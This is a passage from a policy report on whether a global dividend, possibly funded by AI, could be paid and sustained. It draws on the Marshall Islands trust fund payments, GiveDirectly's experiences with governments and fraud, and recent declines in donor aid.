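The fund has approved $32.5 million for fiscal 2027, which should keep payments close to $200 without help from the World Bank. *Trust Fund Committee Approves Fiscal Year 2027 Individual Support Distribution* (2026) sets aside $300,000 of this for administration and $200,000 for audits, or 1.5 percent of the total. GiveDirectly spends 13 percent of each donation on costs. The Marshallese figure is lower partly because it leaves out the cost of managing the investments, and because the government does not need to find the poorest households. Still, the scheme shows that paying everyone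 in a country can be cheap, even when they live on scattered islands.

### Cheques, queues and a digital bond

The government wanted to make the first payment by the end of 2024, but the payment came almost a year late. PITI-VITI's *RMI Economic Review 2024* (2025), from a training programme for Pacific island governments, attributes much of the delay to the time it took to agree procedures with the United States. The social security agency also had to change its computer system and register people on distant atolls. Every applicant, including newborn babies, needed a social security number. The agency paused new applications from late November until January to handle the first payment and give people time to find birth certificates and other documents.

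In the capital, Majuro, people queued for their cheques at the national gymnasium. So many went that the hospital's clinics had no patients, according to the Marianas Business Journal's *Marshall Islands abuzz over universal basic income program*. The second payment came about a month late. By August, queues were much shorter because more people were getting the money in their bank accounts.

Recipients can also choose a mobile wallet called Lomalo, which pays them in USDM1, a digital bond that the government issues and backs with US Treasury bills. Commersant reported that few people used the wallet at first. The IMF doubted that USDM1 would work well for everyday shopping and advised the government not to sell it worldwide. The digital option has therefore added little so far, unlike mobile money in Kenya.

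Finance Minister David Paul told the Pacific Island Times that a small pilot would not have suited a country that needed to reach people on every atoll. Starting everywhere at once was fairer, but it left no group without payments to compare recipients with. Nobody yet knows whether Enra has improved people's health or persuaded anyone to stay in the country. The Marianas Business Journal reported that crowds filled shops and restaurants after earlier payments, but that is little evidence of how families fared over the following three months.

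The effect on prices is also unclear. The country uses the US dollar, so the inflow cannot push up a local currency, and it imports most of what people buy. The IMF expects people to spend much of the money on imports but warns that rents, transport and restaurant meals could become more expensive, and that some people may turn down low-paid work. The government replied that there are more workers than jobs and that $800 a year is too little to matter much. Planned minimum wage increases will make it hard to separate the effect of the payments from that of higher wages.

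### Who can stop the payments

Six people control the fund. The United States appoints three, including the chair; the Marshall Islands appoints two and Taiwan one. They decide by majority vote, and according to PITI-VITI, the chair breaks ties, so the three U.S. appointees win any vote on which they agree. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 48—Territories and Insular Possessions*, all three must be federal officials, chosen by the State, Interior and Treasury departments.

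The Marshallese government must submit a budget for the basic income to this committee every year. The agreement allows payments to individuals but does not require them, so a family has no legal claim if the committee rejects the budget. Both governments must also agree on who is eligible. Everyone eligible must get the same amount, but the governments could set an income limit, which would turn the universal payment into one for the poor.

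The IMF urged the government to propose a targeted scheme for fiscal 2027. It worries that the current scheme uses up money the country needs for things like protection against rising seas, and that it would be hard to cut if the fund did badly. The government argued that targeting would not save much money, and the committee approved another year of payments to resident citizens.

So far the Americans have delayed the payments but not blocked them. They have a reason to be generous as long as they want influence in the Pacific. If that reason disappeared, Marshallese voters could not vote out a US Treasury official as they could their own president.

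### What makes a dividend last

The five schemes differ in how firmly the law protects the payment, whether it keeps up with prices, whether it depends on what the fund or business earns, and whether recipients can remove the people in charge.

| Scheme | Legal entitlement | Protection from inflation | Tied to returns | Control by recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Weak; legislators set the amount | None guaranteed | By formula until 2016 | State elections |
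| Iran | Weak; government sets the amount | None | No | Limited |
| Mongolia | Weak; parliament ended it | None | No | National elections |
| Eastern Band of Cherokee | Strong | Only if profits keep up | Yes, a share of profits | Tribal elections |
| Marshall Islands | Weak; needs yearly approval | Only if returns keep up | Yes, through the 4 percent limit | Two of six seats |

Tying payments to returns is the best protection against Mongolia's mistake of handing out profits before they were made. It can also give some protection from inflation. The Marshallese fund has earned an average of 7.5 percent a year since 2004. A 4 percent withdrawal leaves 3.5 percent, slightly more than the country's average inflation of 2.8 percent over roughly the same period. But the IMF forecast inflation of 5.9 percent for fiscal 2026. If prices kept rising that fast, the payments would slowly lose value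 unless the fund's investments did much better than usual.

A good formula can't protect a dividend if the government can ignore it, as Alaska's did. A constitutional rule protects the principal of Alaska's fund, and the fund has kept growing, but only an ordinary law protects the dividend, and legislators have overridden that law every year since the court's ruling. The Cherokee payments have held up better under stronger law, but the tribe is small and has a profitable casino, so it has also had less reason to break its promise.

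Elections don't always protect a dividend either. Alaskans elected the legislators who cut theirs, and Mongolian parties competed for votes by promising money that the country did not have. But Alaskans could weigh the dividend against schools and taxes, and they can vote differently at the next election. People who receive money from a foreign fund have no such choice. Malawians, for example, could not vote out an American legislature or company board that cut their payments.

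Yelizarova's global fund would have this problem in every country it paid unless its founders dealt with it at the start. They could give recipients' representatives enough votes to block a cut, and let recipients sue if the fund broke its formula. They could also reverse the Marshallese default, so that payments went out every quarter unless a large majority voted to stop them. None of the five schemes has tried this combination across borders. Somebody would have to choose the representatives, and governments of recipient countries would probably want those seats for themselves.

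## How recipient governments affect what people receive

If a foreign fund offers a farmer $25 every quarter, her own government has a lot of control over whether she gets it. Officials decide whether the fund may work in the country. They also issue the identity card she needs for a mobile-money account, license the company that runs the account and set the rules for changing dollars into local currency. When the $25 arrives, they can tax it, demand a share of it or cut another benefit she receives.

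### Permission from two governments

In September 2020 Uganda's government stopped all of GiveDirectly's work in the country, although the cabinet had vetted the charity's newest programme and two ministries were leading it. The programme was meant to give 120,000 people in six cities about $27 a month for three months, with nearly $10 million of American funding. GiveDirectly had paid 19,000 of them before the order (GiveDirectly, 2020).

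According to Devex's *In Uganda, a government suspension results in a $10M loss for GiveDirectly*, the country's regulator of charities had asked about GiveDirectly's registration, the source of its money and whether cash would make people lazy. The American embassy said nobody had found irregularities. But the suspension left GiveDirectly unable to fulfil its contract with the US government, which withdrew its funding. Another 18,000 people in GiveDirectly's other Ugandan programmes also stopped getting payments.

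The government did not object to cash transfers in general, since at about the same time it launched a cash programme with the World Food Programme (WFP) for 56,000 people. The vote-buying rumours were more likely the problem, because an election was only a few months away. President Museveni eventually told his prime minister to work on reopening the charity's operations. By then the charity had $30 million available for Uganda, according to Nile Post's *Museveni pardons NGO GiveDirectly; to give shs106bn cash to Ugandans*.

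Elections are still a risky time for outside organisations in Uganda. Human Rights Watch's *Uganda Government Suspends Civic Groups Ahead of Elections* (2026) reports that the government indefinitely suspended human rights, media and election-monitoring groups in January 2026. A permanent dividend would have to continue through every election, so it couldn't be scheduled around them as a charity's short programme can.

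The government of the country that sends the money can block it too. After two earthquakes hit Venezuela in June 2026, GiveDirectly got cash to more than 3,700 people within 21 days, despite a shortage of banknotes and American sanctions that left few ways to pay people. Baker McKenzie's *OFAC Issues General License for Earthquake Relief Efforts in Venezuela* (2026) explains that the US Treasury had issued a licence for earthquake relief, valid until 23 October. OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, says an amended version also covers taxes and fees that relief groups pay to the Venezuelan government. A dividend would need a permanent licence, which the Treasury would have to grant without the pressure of an emergency.

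A licence doesn't guarantee that banks will cooperate. Banks had rejected or delayed transactions, or closed accounts, for all nine organisations then delivering American aid in Venezuela, according to Devex's *GAO report shows US sanctions impact humanitarian assistance*. While Nicolás Maduro was president, Reuters also reported that the UN's humanitarian office had halted cash payments through local charities because the Venezuelan government's banking rules were unclear.

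Exchange controls can reduce what a family receives from a payment even if no one steals any of it. Venezuela has an official exchange rate and a parallel market rate, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) puts the gap between them at about 15 percent in July 2026. Suppose a dollar is worth 100 bolívars at the official rate and 115 on the parallel market. A family paid at the official rate gets 13 percent less than the dollars would fetch on the parallel market, and whoever bought the dollars at the official rate keeps the difference. The fund's audits would show no loss, because the family would receive every bolívar the fund sent.

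### Identity cards and phone accounts

Mobile money usually requires an official identity document, which only a government can issue. When GiveDirectly planned to pay $550 to each of about 73,000 adults in one Malawian sub-district, more than 5,000 residents needed their first government ID. The charity arranged these with the national registration office. Without these IDs, about 7 percent of the adults could have missed the payment.

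Togo shows how fast a government with good records can pay people. In April 2020 it launched Novissi, an emergency scheme for informal workers who had lost income in the pandemic. A worker dialled a short code on any basic phone and entered her voter card number. The system checked her occupation and home district against the electoral register. If she qualified, the money went to her mobile account, often within minutes. Women got about $22 a month and men about $20. *Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid* (Emily Aiken, Suzanne Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes a later extension to poor rural districts, which GiveDirectly paid for.

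A charity could not have built a register of most Togolese adults in a few weeks. But people who lacked a voter card or access to a phone could not enrol. A less honest government could also use the same records to exclude a district that votes for the opposition. A fund that relied on a government's list would need to run its own surveys to find out who was missing.

Better identification can also reduce theft by officials. In *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) studied the Indian trial of biometric payment cards in which wages later rose. Before the cards, officials in Andhra Pradesh could report work that nobody had done and keep the pay. With the cards, villagers collected their money from a bank's local agent after a fingerprint check. Two years later, households were earning 24 percent more from the rural jobs programme, although the government was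 spending no more on it. The share of the programme's money that went missing had fallen by about two-fifths, and payments arrived sooner.

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2023), by the same researchers, reports a much worse result in another Indian state, Jharkhand, where the government made fingerprint checks compulsory for subsidised food. The checks did not reduce theft at first, and the 23 percent of beneficiaries who had not registered an ID lost about a tenth of their benefits. Andhra Pradesh, by contrast, had kept paying people who did not yet have cards. A dividend could follow Andhra Pradesh's example by keeping a slower, paper-based option for people whose documents or fingerprints fail.

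### How staff in Congo stole the payments

Cash transfers that bypass government officials can still be stolen. In 2022, GiveDirectly staff in the Democratic Republic of the Congo stole just under $1.2 million, or 0.8 percent of what the charity delivered worldwide that year. GiveDirectly's *Fraud in D.R.C* (2023) explains how they did it.

Recipients normally take their SIM card, the chip that links a phone to a money account, to an independent agent who registers it in their name. In remote parts of South Kivu, the nearest agent was often far away and militias made the journey dangerous, so GiveDirectly let its own staff register the cards. Some staff registered cards in villagers' names, kept them and put different cards in the villagers' phones. When payments started in August, the money went to the stolen cards. The thieves had recruited colleagues in the audit team and the call centre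 to suppress complaints, and mobile-money agents to help move the money.

The theft went on for five months, until newly hired auditors noticed signs of fraud in another programme in nearby Ituri province. GiveDirectly had paid people without going through the state, but it needed the local prosecutor's help to get the phone company records that confirmed the theft.

About 1,900 families lost their first five months of payments. Some had taken on debts, and The African Mirror's *GiveDirectly cash aid fraud led to broken families and mounting debts* found them still struggling long after the fraud was discovered. GiveDirectly recovered $11,500, about 1 percent of the loss. It replaced many of its Congolese staff, sent recipients back to independent agents to register their cards, and set up a whistleblowing line outside the management chain. Payments restarted in February 2024, first in one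 pilot village and then in others. GiveDirectly expected to be paying all 5,191 families in the programme again by December 2024, and it was repaying those who had lost money.

Known losses in other years have been much smaller. Teti and Odero (2021), in *$241,633 was lost to fraud this year*, put them at 0.23 percent of the money delivered. GiveDirectly's *2024 Risk Report* (2025) gives 0.31 percent for 2023 and 0.19 percent for 2024, and its *2025 Risk & Ethics Report* (2026) gives 0.27 percent for 2025, or about $390,000 out of $146 million. The figures include bribes and thefts after recipients have the money, which many organisations don't count. But they cover only what GiveDirectly detects, and in South Kivu some of the people responsible for detecting fraud were taking part in it.

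### The price of fewer visits

A fund that paid hundreds of millions of people could not visit each of them several times. GiveDirectly's 2025 results suggest that fewer visits mean more fraud. In one Congolese programme, the charity selected and paid displaced people remotely, and 2.98 percent of the money went missing, eleven times its overall rate. In Malawi, staff began meeting people once before payment instead of twice. By August, 9.8 percent of those enrolled were imposters who did not qualify. Extra checks reduced this to 0.8 percent before any money went out.

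Remote payment could still be worthwhile. GiveDirectly spends about 13 cents of each dollar on costs, so a method that cut this to 6 cents and lost 3 cents to theft would leave more money for recipients. But the losses would be uneven, and a few families, often the most isolated, may lose their whole payments. The Congolese staff chose remote villages because people there were unlikely to complain. A fund would need to set aside money to repay victims quickly. GiveDirectly took more than a year to begin repayments.

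A universal dividend would prevent some of this fraud because nobody would need to pose as poor to qualify. Eligibility problems, including such posing, made up 35 percent of GiveDirectly's fraud investigations in 2025. People could still enrol twice or invent relatives, and scammers would have more targets. GiveDirectly received about 985 reports of scams in 2025, mostly about people on WhatsApp who pretended to work for it. The charity asks phone companies to block the scammers' numbers, which works only where it has good relations with the companies.

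### Paying women under the Taliban

The best evidence on paying people under a hostile government comes from Afghanistan. *Can Digital Aid Deliver During Humanitarian Crises?* (Callen, Fajardo-Steinhäuser and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of payments to 2,409 very poor households headed by women in Kabul, Herat and Mazar-i-Sharif. Local councils elected before the Taliban takeover chose the women. An American charity then sent each of them about $45 every two weeks for two months through HesabPay, an Afghan payments company. The women could spend the money on anything sold by participating shops, but could not withdraw it as cash.

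A lottery decided which half of the women got the money first. While receiving it, the first group skipped meals on 0.76 fewer days a week than the women still waiting. They were also much happier, but this effect disappeared as soon as the payments stopped. Delivery cost 6.7 cents per dollar, compared with WFP's worldwide average of 17 cents for cash aid.

Nearly two-thirds of the women had never been to school, yet 99.75 percent used the technology, helped by a practice purchase during enrolment. Experts whom the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected only 43 percent to manage it. Under 2 percent of the women reported that local authorities had tried to tax them, compared with the roughly 40 percent the experts had expected. The rate was about the same among women who had not yet received anything.

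Some women may have been afraid to report demands from the Taliban, so the researchers first asked whether they knew anyone who had faced such demands. They found very few cases this way too. They also tried to question the 26 shopkeepers who had handled the practice purchases, and reached 19.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the programme was small. Four payments of $45 to 2,409 households come to about $434,000, too little to attract much government interest. Paying $100 a year to each of Afghanistan's roughly 40 million people would cost about $4 billion a year, and the Taliban would have a strong reason to want a share. Even without taking money directly from recipients, they could collect some of it by taxing shops and charging duty on the extra imports.

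The programme still involved the authorities to some extent. The councils told local Taliban officials about it to keep staff and recipients safe, and HesabPay operates under a central bank licence. Refugees International's *Fit for Purpose* found that aid agencies could limit Taliban interference, but only through regular contact with Taliban officials, which some donors could not accept. Moving dollars into the country was also hard. *Digital Humanitarian Payments to Vulnerable Afghans* (2023), by Callen and colleagues, reports that aid agencies had to fly in tens of millions of dollars in banknotes because the central bank's reserves were frozen.

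### When the money goes to officials

Aid that goes through governments can end up in private bank accounts abroad. *Elite capture of foreign aid*, by Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers, compares when highly aid-dependent countries received aid with changes in their deposits in foreign banks. When aid arrived, deposits rose sharply in places known for bank secrecy but not in other financial centres. Wars, disasters and financial crises did not explain the pattern. At the sample average, the increase equalled about 7.5 percent of the aid, and this share tended to be higher where aid was larger relative to GDP.

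The data don't identify the owners of the accounts, so some of the money could belong to contractors who earned it honestly. The estimate also leaves out anything that officials stole and spent at home. It is therefore not directly comparable with GiveDirectly's 0.27 percent, which counts only fraud that investigators found. The estimate is still a good reason not to send a very large dividend through the treasury of a country with weak controls. Local officials can misuse cash programmes too. Eco-Business' *Congo’s GiveDirectly fraud and the future of cash transfers* reports allegations that Kenyan officials steered pandemic payments to friends and family.

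Governments can also tax transfers openly. Ghana introduced a 1.5 percent levy on electronic transfers in 2022, later lowered the rate, and repealed the levy in 2025. A 1.5 percent levy would take $1.50 from a $100 dividend, much less than the recipient would lose to a 15 percent exchange rate gap.

Recipients could lose more if their government cuts its own spending. Suppose a government gives poor old people $30 a year, and a foreign fund starts giving everyone $100. If the government stops its own payment, each of them gains only $70, and the government has $30 per person to spend on something else, such as clinics or soldiers.

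Research on health aid suggests that governments make such cuts, but not how large the cuts are. *Public Financing of Health in Developing Countries* (Lu, Schneider and colleagues, 2010) found that governments reduced their own health spending by 43 cents to $1.14 for each dollar of health aid they received. When donors gave the money to other organisations instead, governments spent more of their own on health. Batniji and Bendavid (2012) re-examined the data and found that the apparent cuts depended on a few unusual or unreliable observations. A fund could ask governments to promise not to cut anything, but it would struggle to enforce the promise because nobody knows what a government would have spent otherwise.

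### Deaton, Moss and the need for taxes

The economist Angus Deaton argues in *The Great Escape* (2013) that foreign aid can make a government less responsive to its citizens. A government that depends on taxes needs its citizens' cooperation, so it has to give them something in return, such as schools, courts or a vote. If foreign aid pays its bills instead, it can ignore them. Deaton thinks this damage can outweigh the good aid does, especially where aid funds much of the government's budget.

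In *Oil to Cash* (CGD, 2011), Todd Moss proposed a way for oil-rich countries to avoid a similar problem. The government would pay oil revenue to all citizens in regular, equal amounts and then tax part of it back. If it pays each citizen $100 and collects $10 in tax, it ends up with the same budget as if it had kept the $10. But each citizen has handed over $10 and may want to know what happened to it. The government also has to build a working tax office.

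Some evidence supports the second half of Moss's argument. Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied a Congolese city that sent tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Political participation was about 5 percentage points higher in those neighbourhoods, where more residents attended public meetings with officials or filled in evaluations of the government. Few people paid, so being asked to pay seems to have been enough to make some of them demand a say.

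Studies of Brazilian towns support Deaton's worry about money that officials did not have to collect. Federal transfers to these towns jump when their population passes certain thresholds, so researchers can compare similar towns just above and below each one. Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2013), in *The Political Resource Curse*, found that larger transfers led to more corruption and less educated candidates for mayor. Caselli and Michaels (2013) found that towns with oil revenue reported spending more on public services, but that residents saw little improvement. Gadenne (2017), in *Tax Me, but Spend Wisely?*, found that extra tax revenue improved local schools but larger federal transfers did not.

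All the Brazilian money went to municipal governments, but a dividend would go to residents. The recipient government would still need taxes to pay its soldiers and teachers, so the simplest form of Deaton's argument would not apply.

Ahmed (2012) found in *The Perils of Unearned Foreign Income* that aid and remittances both helped authoritarian governments stay in power, using data on 97 countries from 1975 to 2004. To test whether the income was the cause, he used the fact that high oil prices increase aid and remittances to poor Muslim countries that have no oil. He argues that families with money from abroad buy their own food and medicine, so a ruler can spend less on welfare and more on rewarding supporters. A dividend could have the same effect even if none of it reached the treasury.

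Money from abroad can also make people harder to control. In *Remittances and Protest in Dictatorships*, Escribà-Folch, Meseguer and Wright (2018) found that remittances increased protest in authoritarian countries, mainly in areas that already opposed the government. A family that doesn't depend on the ruling party for food or a job has less to lose by protesting. It is hard to say which effect is stronger, and the answer may depend on how much a regime relies on handouts to keep people loyal.

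A randomised trial in northern Uganda tested how voters respond to benefits. A government programme gave groups of young adults cash grants of nearly $400 per member to start businesses. Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala (2018) found in *Do Anti-Poverty Programs Sway Voters?* that recipients were no more likely to support the ruling party afterwards, but were more likely to campaign and vote for the opposition. The researchers think higher incomes freed recipients from relying on the party. This is encouraging for citizens, but it could give rulers a good reason to keep a foreign fund out.

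Guiteras and Mobarak studied a programme in Bangladesh that helped people build latrines (*Does Development Aid Undermine Political Accountability?*, 2015). People gave local leaders credit for the programme when they did not know how their village had been chosen, but not when they won a subsidy in a public lottery. Telling people who was behind the programme also removed the undeserved credit. A fund could do this cheaply by naming itself and its payment formula in every text message.

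These studies suggest that paying individuals does less political harm than paying governments, though it could still prolong some dictatorships. Moss's tax makes most sense where citizens can vote out a government that wastes the money. Under a dictatorship, it would just give the ruler more revenue.

### Through, around or together

A fund could send money through the government's own payment system, bypass it by using charities and private companies, or share the work with the government. In GiveDirectly's partnerships with Malawi and Rwanda, the governments help with records and planning, but the charity keeps control of the money and sends it straight to recipients.

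| | Through the state | Around the state | Jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable democracy | Cheapest, with courts and a press to expose theft | Duplicates a system that works | Useful at first, while the fund tests the system |
| Weak state | High risk of theft and missing records | Possible, but costly and open to fraud by staff | Best option where ministers cooperate |
| Hostile regime | The regime chooses who gets paid | Possible on a small scale and easy to stop | Gives the regime a veto over recipients |

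In a capable democracy such as India, the fund should pay people through the state's system and spend some of the money this saves on checking that payments arrive. Random phone calls to recipients would reveal missing payments, and a published list of what each district should receive would help journalists investigate shortfalls. The main danger is that the government cuts its own benefits in response, and voters are better placed than a foreign fund to prevent that.

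A weak state can't run the system alone, but a charity can't replace the state, which has to issue identity cards, license phone companies and prosecute thieves. GiveDirectly's *risks we faced delivering cash in 2025* (2026) describes how fighting in eastern Congo forced the charity to suspend work and evacuate its international staff in January 2025. It resumed the following month with major changes to its operations. Paying people there will cost more per dollar delivered than in India, and some months the payment will not arrive, which families need to know before they borrow against it.

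Private payment companies are the most promising way to deliver transfers under a hostile regime, and the Afghan trial suggests starting with small sums in cities where many shops accept the payments. The fund could also say in advance what would make it stop paying, such as officials choosing the recipients or taking a set share of the money. But that threat would be hard to carry out, because families would lose their income while officials would lose only the money they had been taking.

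## Whether donor countries keep paying: budgets, pledges and opinion surveys

A dividend would need new money every year, even if the payment system worked perfectly. Official aid is the longest-running example of rich countries regularly paying poor ones, so it is the best guide to whether taxpayers would keep funding a dividend.

### The 0.7 percent target

In 1970 the UN General Assembly called on rich countries to raise official aid to 0.7 percent of their national income by about 1975. The resolution was not binding, and the United States never accepted the target. Donors as a group have never given much more than half the target. In 2025 they gave 0.26 percent, and only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded 0.7 percent, according to the OECD (2026).

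If every donor had met the target in 2025, aid would have totaled about $470 billion, nearly $300 billion more than donors gave. That increase would almost cover the $304 billion a year that *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* estimates is needed to cut extreme poverty to 1 percent. Most donors accepted the target decades before anyone proposed an AI dividend, and they have missed it ever since.

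Aid fell sharply after the Cold War. It dropped three years in a row between 1992 and 1995, according to the OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026), and by the end of the decade it had fallen from about a third of 1 percent of donors' income to less than a quarter of 1 percent. The United States had used aid to keep allies out of the Soviet camp and no longer needed to. Many donors were also trying to reduce their deficits in those years, so the end of the Cold War was probably not the only cause.

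At the Gleneagles summit in 2005, the leaders of the largest rich economies promised to raise aid by about $50 billion a year by 2010, with half of the increase going to Africa. Aid rose by only about three-fifths of the promised amount, and Africa got less than half of the increase it was promised. The 2008 financial crisis explains little of the gap. Some donors, including Italy, never budgeted for the increase.

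Between 2019 and 2023 aid grew by 32.7 percent after inflation, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). It grew even in 2020, when donors' economies shrank by 4.1 percent. But much of the new money went to Ukraine, whose aid rose from $1 billion in 2021 to $18.6 billion in 2023. Another part was spent inside donor countries, because governments may count the first year's cost of hosting refugees as aid. Excluding aid to Ukraine and refugee costs, aid had already begun to stagnate in 2021, according to *Global aid gap widens as major donors prioritize higher military spending* (2026), a press release from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

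In 2025 aid fell by 23.1 percent after inflation, to $174.3 billion, the largest drop on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 percent, to $29.0 billion, which made Germany the largest donor for the first time. In April 2026 the OECD projected a further fall of 5.8 percent for the year. In June it projected a fall of 6.9 percent, using a slightly different measure that subtracts loan repayments. The OECD expects donors to be giving 0.21 percent of their income by 2028, about the same share as at the low point around 2000.

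Aid to the poorest countries is falling by more than the average. Direct aid from donor governments to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3 percent in 2025, and the OECD projects a further fall of 11.6 percent in 2026. In Malawi, foreign money pays for about 60 percent of health spending, and the OECD expects direct health aid to the country to halve between 2024 and 2026. If a dividend started there now, families might have to spend part of it on care that donors used to provide.

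### Whether donors got tired

Aid fell in 2025, only two years after reaching a record, and the United States alone accounted for three-quarters of the fall. The OECD figures imply that the other donors together cut their aid by about 8 percent. This is not the pattern we would expect from *donor fatigue*, a decline in the willingness of governments or voters to keep giving. If fatigue explained the cuts, aid would have drifted down in most donor countries while public support faded.

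The American cut began in January 2025, when President Trump returned to office and froze most foreign aid. By July, his administration had closed the country's main aid agency. Trump had also proposed cutting foreign aid by about a third in his first term, but Congress refused, so his opposition alone does not explain the cut. In 2025, the administration stopped the spending first and Congress mostly went along.

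Elsewhere, the party in power seems to matter less. In Britain, a Conservative government cut aid from 0.7 to 0.5 percent of national income in 2021, blaming the cost of the pandemic. Labour campaigned in 2024 on a promise to restore aid to 0.7 percent when the public finances allowed, but within a year of winning the election it announced a cut to 0.3 percent.

Budget deficits alone are a weak explanation for the aid cuts. Donors' economies grew by 1.7 percent in 2025, and aid had risen through much worse years. Aid is also too small for cuts to it to solve a budget problem. France's deficit was roughly 5 percent of GDP in 2025, more than ten times its aid budget. The OECD calls the cuts policy choices, and calculates that aid would rise by 1.4 percent in 2026 if donors held it at the same share of national income.

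Many governments say they need the money they cut from aid for defence. *Rising Military Spending in the Context of Falling Development Assistance* (Tian and Liang 2026), a report funded by the Gates Foundation, finds that the savings from aid are small compared with planned increases in military spending. Britain is a partial exception. According to CGD, its plan for 2027 raises defence spending by 0.2 percent of GDP and pays for the whole increase by cutting aid by the same share of national income. The cut would cover very little of the increase needed to reach the government's longer-term goal of 3 percent of GDP.

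Defence spending does not explain other donors' aid cuts well. Germany changed its constitution so that it could borrow for most of its military spending, yet its aid fell by 17.4 percent in 2025. American military spending fell by 7.5 percent that year, when the United States also made large aid cuts. According to SIPRI, military spending fell mainly because the United States approved no new military aid for Ukraine. SIPRI also notes that donors' aid and military budgets rose together until 2022.

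Donors are more willing to keep paying when they have a strategic interest. American aid to Ukraine fell by 91.1 percent in 2025, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the total American cut, but 23 other donor countries increased theirs. Including money from EU institutions, Ukraine received $44.9 billion, compared with $29.2 billion for all of sub-Saharan Africa. European governments funded a neighbour whose defeat would threaten them while cutting aid to countries whose troubles seemed further away.

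Fatigue may still be part of the explanation. Twenty-six of the 34 donors gave less in 2025, and ordinary aid was already stagnating before Trump's return. But the evidence suggests that governments are more responsible than voters. A finance minister who needs to save money will look for spending whose beneficiaries cannot vote, and aid is the obvious choice. A dividend paid from the same budget would be just as vulnerable to cuts.

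### Arrangements that lasted longer

Some international payments have continued through changes of government and tight budgets. In 2006 France began adding a charge to every plane ticket, from €1 on a short economy flight to €40 on a long one in business class. Most of the money went to Unitaid, an international agency that buys medicines and tests for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. The charge raised money without a yearly argument over the aid budget, and few passengers noticed it.

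But governments can redirect the revenue from a levy even when it is collected automatically. France later capped the amount going to development at €210 million a year and spent the rest elsewhere. It sharply raised the charge in 2025, mainly to reduce its own deficit. Only a handful of other countries adopted the levy, and the United States did not. The capped amount is less than a thousandth of the $304 billion, and its small size may be one reason it lasted.

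The World Bank's fund for the poorest countries asks donors for new money every three years. Donors negotiate together, so each can see what the others are offering, and they get votes in return. The fund lends most of the money and borrows against the repayments. In the last round, in 2024, it turned $23.7 billion of contributions into a $100 billion programme. In 2025, donors' core support for the World Bank rose by 6.4 percent, according to the OECD, while their core support for the UN fell by 27 percent. Some of the payments to the World Bank probably honoured pledges made before the cuts, so the next round will be a better test of whether donors keep paying.

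The European Union's regional funds are the largest and most durable of these arrangements. Since 1975 they have paid for roads, training and business support, mostly in poorer regions, and the current programme is worth about €392 billion over seven years. Member governments agree on the total in advance, and each owes a contribution under European law. When Britain left in 2020, it agreed to pay its share of the budgets it had signed up to.

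The paying countries also get something back. A German firm can sell machines to a Polish factory without tariffs, and some of the money goes to poorer parts of Germany. Poland can also veto each new seven-year budget, while Malawi has no such veto and buys few German machines.

The climate pledge of 2009 had none of these supports. Rich countries promised to provide or mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer countries deal with climate change, but they never agreed how much each owed or exactly what would count. They reached the total in 2022, two years late and mostly with loans. In 2024 governments set a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, again without specifying how much should be grants.

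| Arrangement | Source of money | What payers get back | Who can enforce payment | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary aid | Yearly budgets | Some influence | Nobody | Fell 23.1 percent in 2025 |
| French ticket charge | A tax on each flight | Very little | Nobody abroad | Began in 2006; France later capped the aid share |
| World Bank fund | Pledges every three years | Votes | Nobody, but a defaulter loses influence | Core support for the bank rose in 2025 |
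| EU regional funds | Contributions to a seven-year budget | Open trade and some of the money | European courts | Running since 1975 |
| 2009 climate pledge | Each country's choice | A climate agreement | Nobody | Two years late |

A legal obligation helps only if somebody outside the government can enforce it. Britain wrote the 0.7 percent target into law in 2015. If the government missed the target, a minister had to explain why to Parliament, but no court could order the government to pay, and the law did not prevent either of the later cuts. Under the European rules, other governments and a court can enforce a country's contribution.

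An AI dividend could copy the ticket charge fairly easily by taking a fixed share of a tax on AI companies. Copying the regional funds would be much harder, because few poor countries apart from the Marshall Islands have much that the payers want. A treaty could create the legal duty, but governments would first have to want one.

### What voters say they want

Opinion surveys suggest that voters are more generous than their governments. In *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025) used a 2021 survey of 40,680 people in 20 countries, then surveyed 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and Britain in 2023. Adrien Fabre leads a group that campaigns for global redistribution, so checks on these results matter.

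The researchers asked mainly about a scheme that resembles a global dividend. Companies would have to buy permits to emit carbon, and the revenue would fund an equal cash payment to every adult in the world. The researchers told respondents how much the average person in their country would lose and tested whether they had understood. Fifty-four percent of Americans and 76 percent of Europeans supported the scheme.

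People may exaggerate their generosity to a pollster, so the researchers also measured support in a way that hid individual answers. They gave people a list of policies and asked only how many they supported. The average was 1.32 among people whose list left out the climate scheme and 1.94 among those whose list included it. The difference implies that about 62 percent supported the scheme. When asked directly, 65 percent said they did, a gap small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

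They also asked people to sign a petition and told them that the head of state's office would receive the results. Support did not change significantly in the United States and fell to 69 percent in Europe. In another test, people chose between two made-up political programmes, only one of which included the scheme. Sixty percent of Europeans and 58 percent of non-Republican Americans chose the programme with the scheme.

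These are good checks against lying, but sincere opinions can still change easily. Support was 11 points lower among American respondents who first read six arguments against the scheme and three in favour, and a real campaign would be longer and better funded. When people explained their views in their own words, only about a tenth mentioned poverty. More mentioned the environment, and an AI dividend would do nothing for the climate.

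Fabre and colleagues also asked people about ordinary aid, after telling them how much their country gives. Sixty-two percent wanted it to give more and fewer than 16 percent wanted it to give less, but only 17 percent wanted an increase without conditions. Among those who set conditions, 73 percent wanted to be sure the money would reach people in need, and 48 percent wanted other rich countries to give more. A dividend paid straight to people's phones could meet the first condition better than most aid does, but it would not meet the second if only one country funded it.

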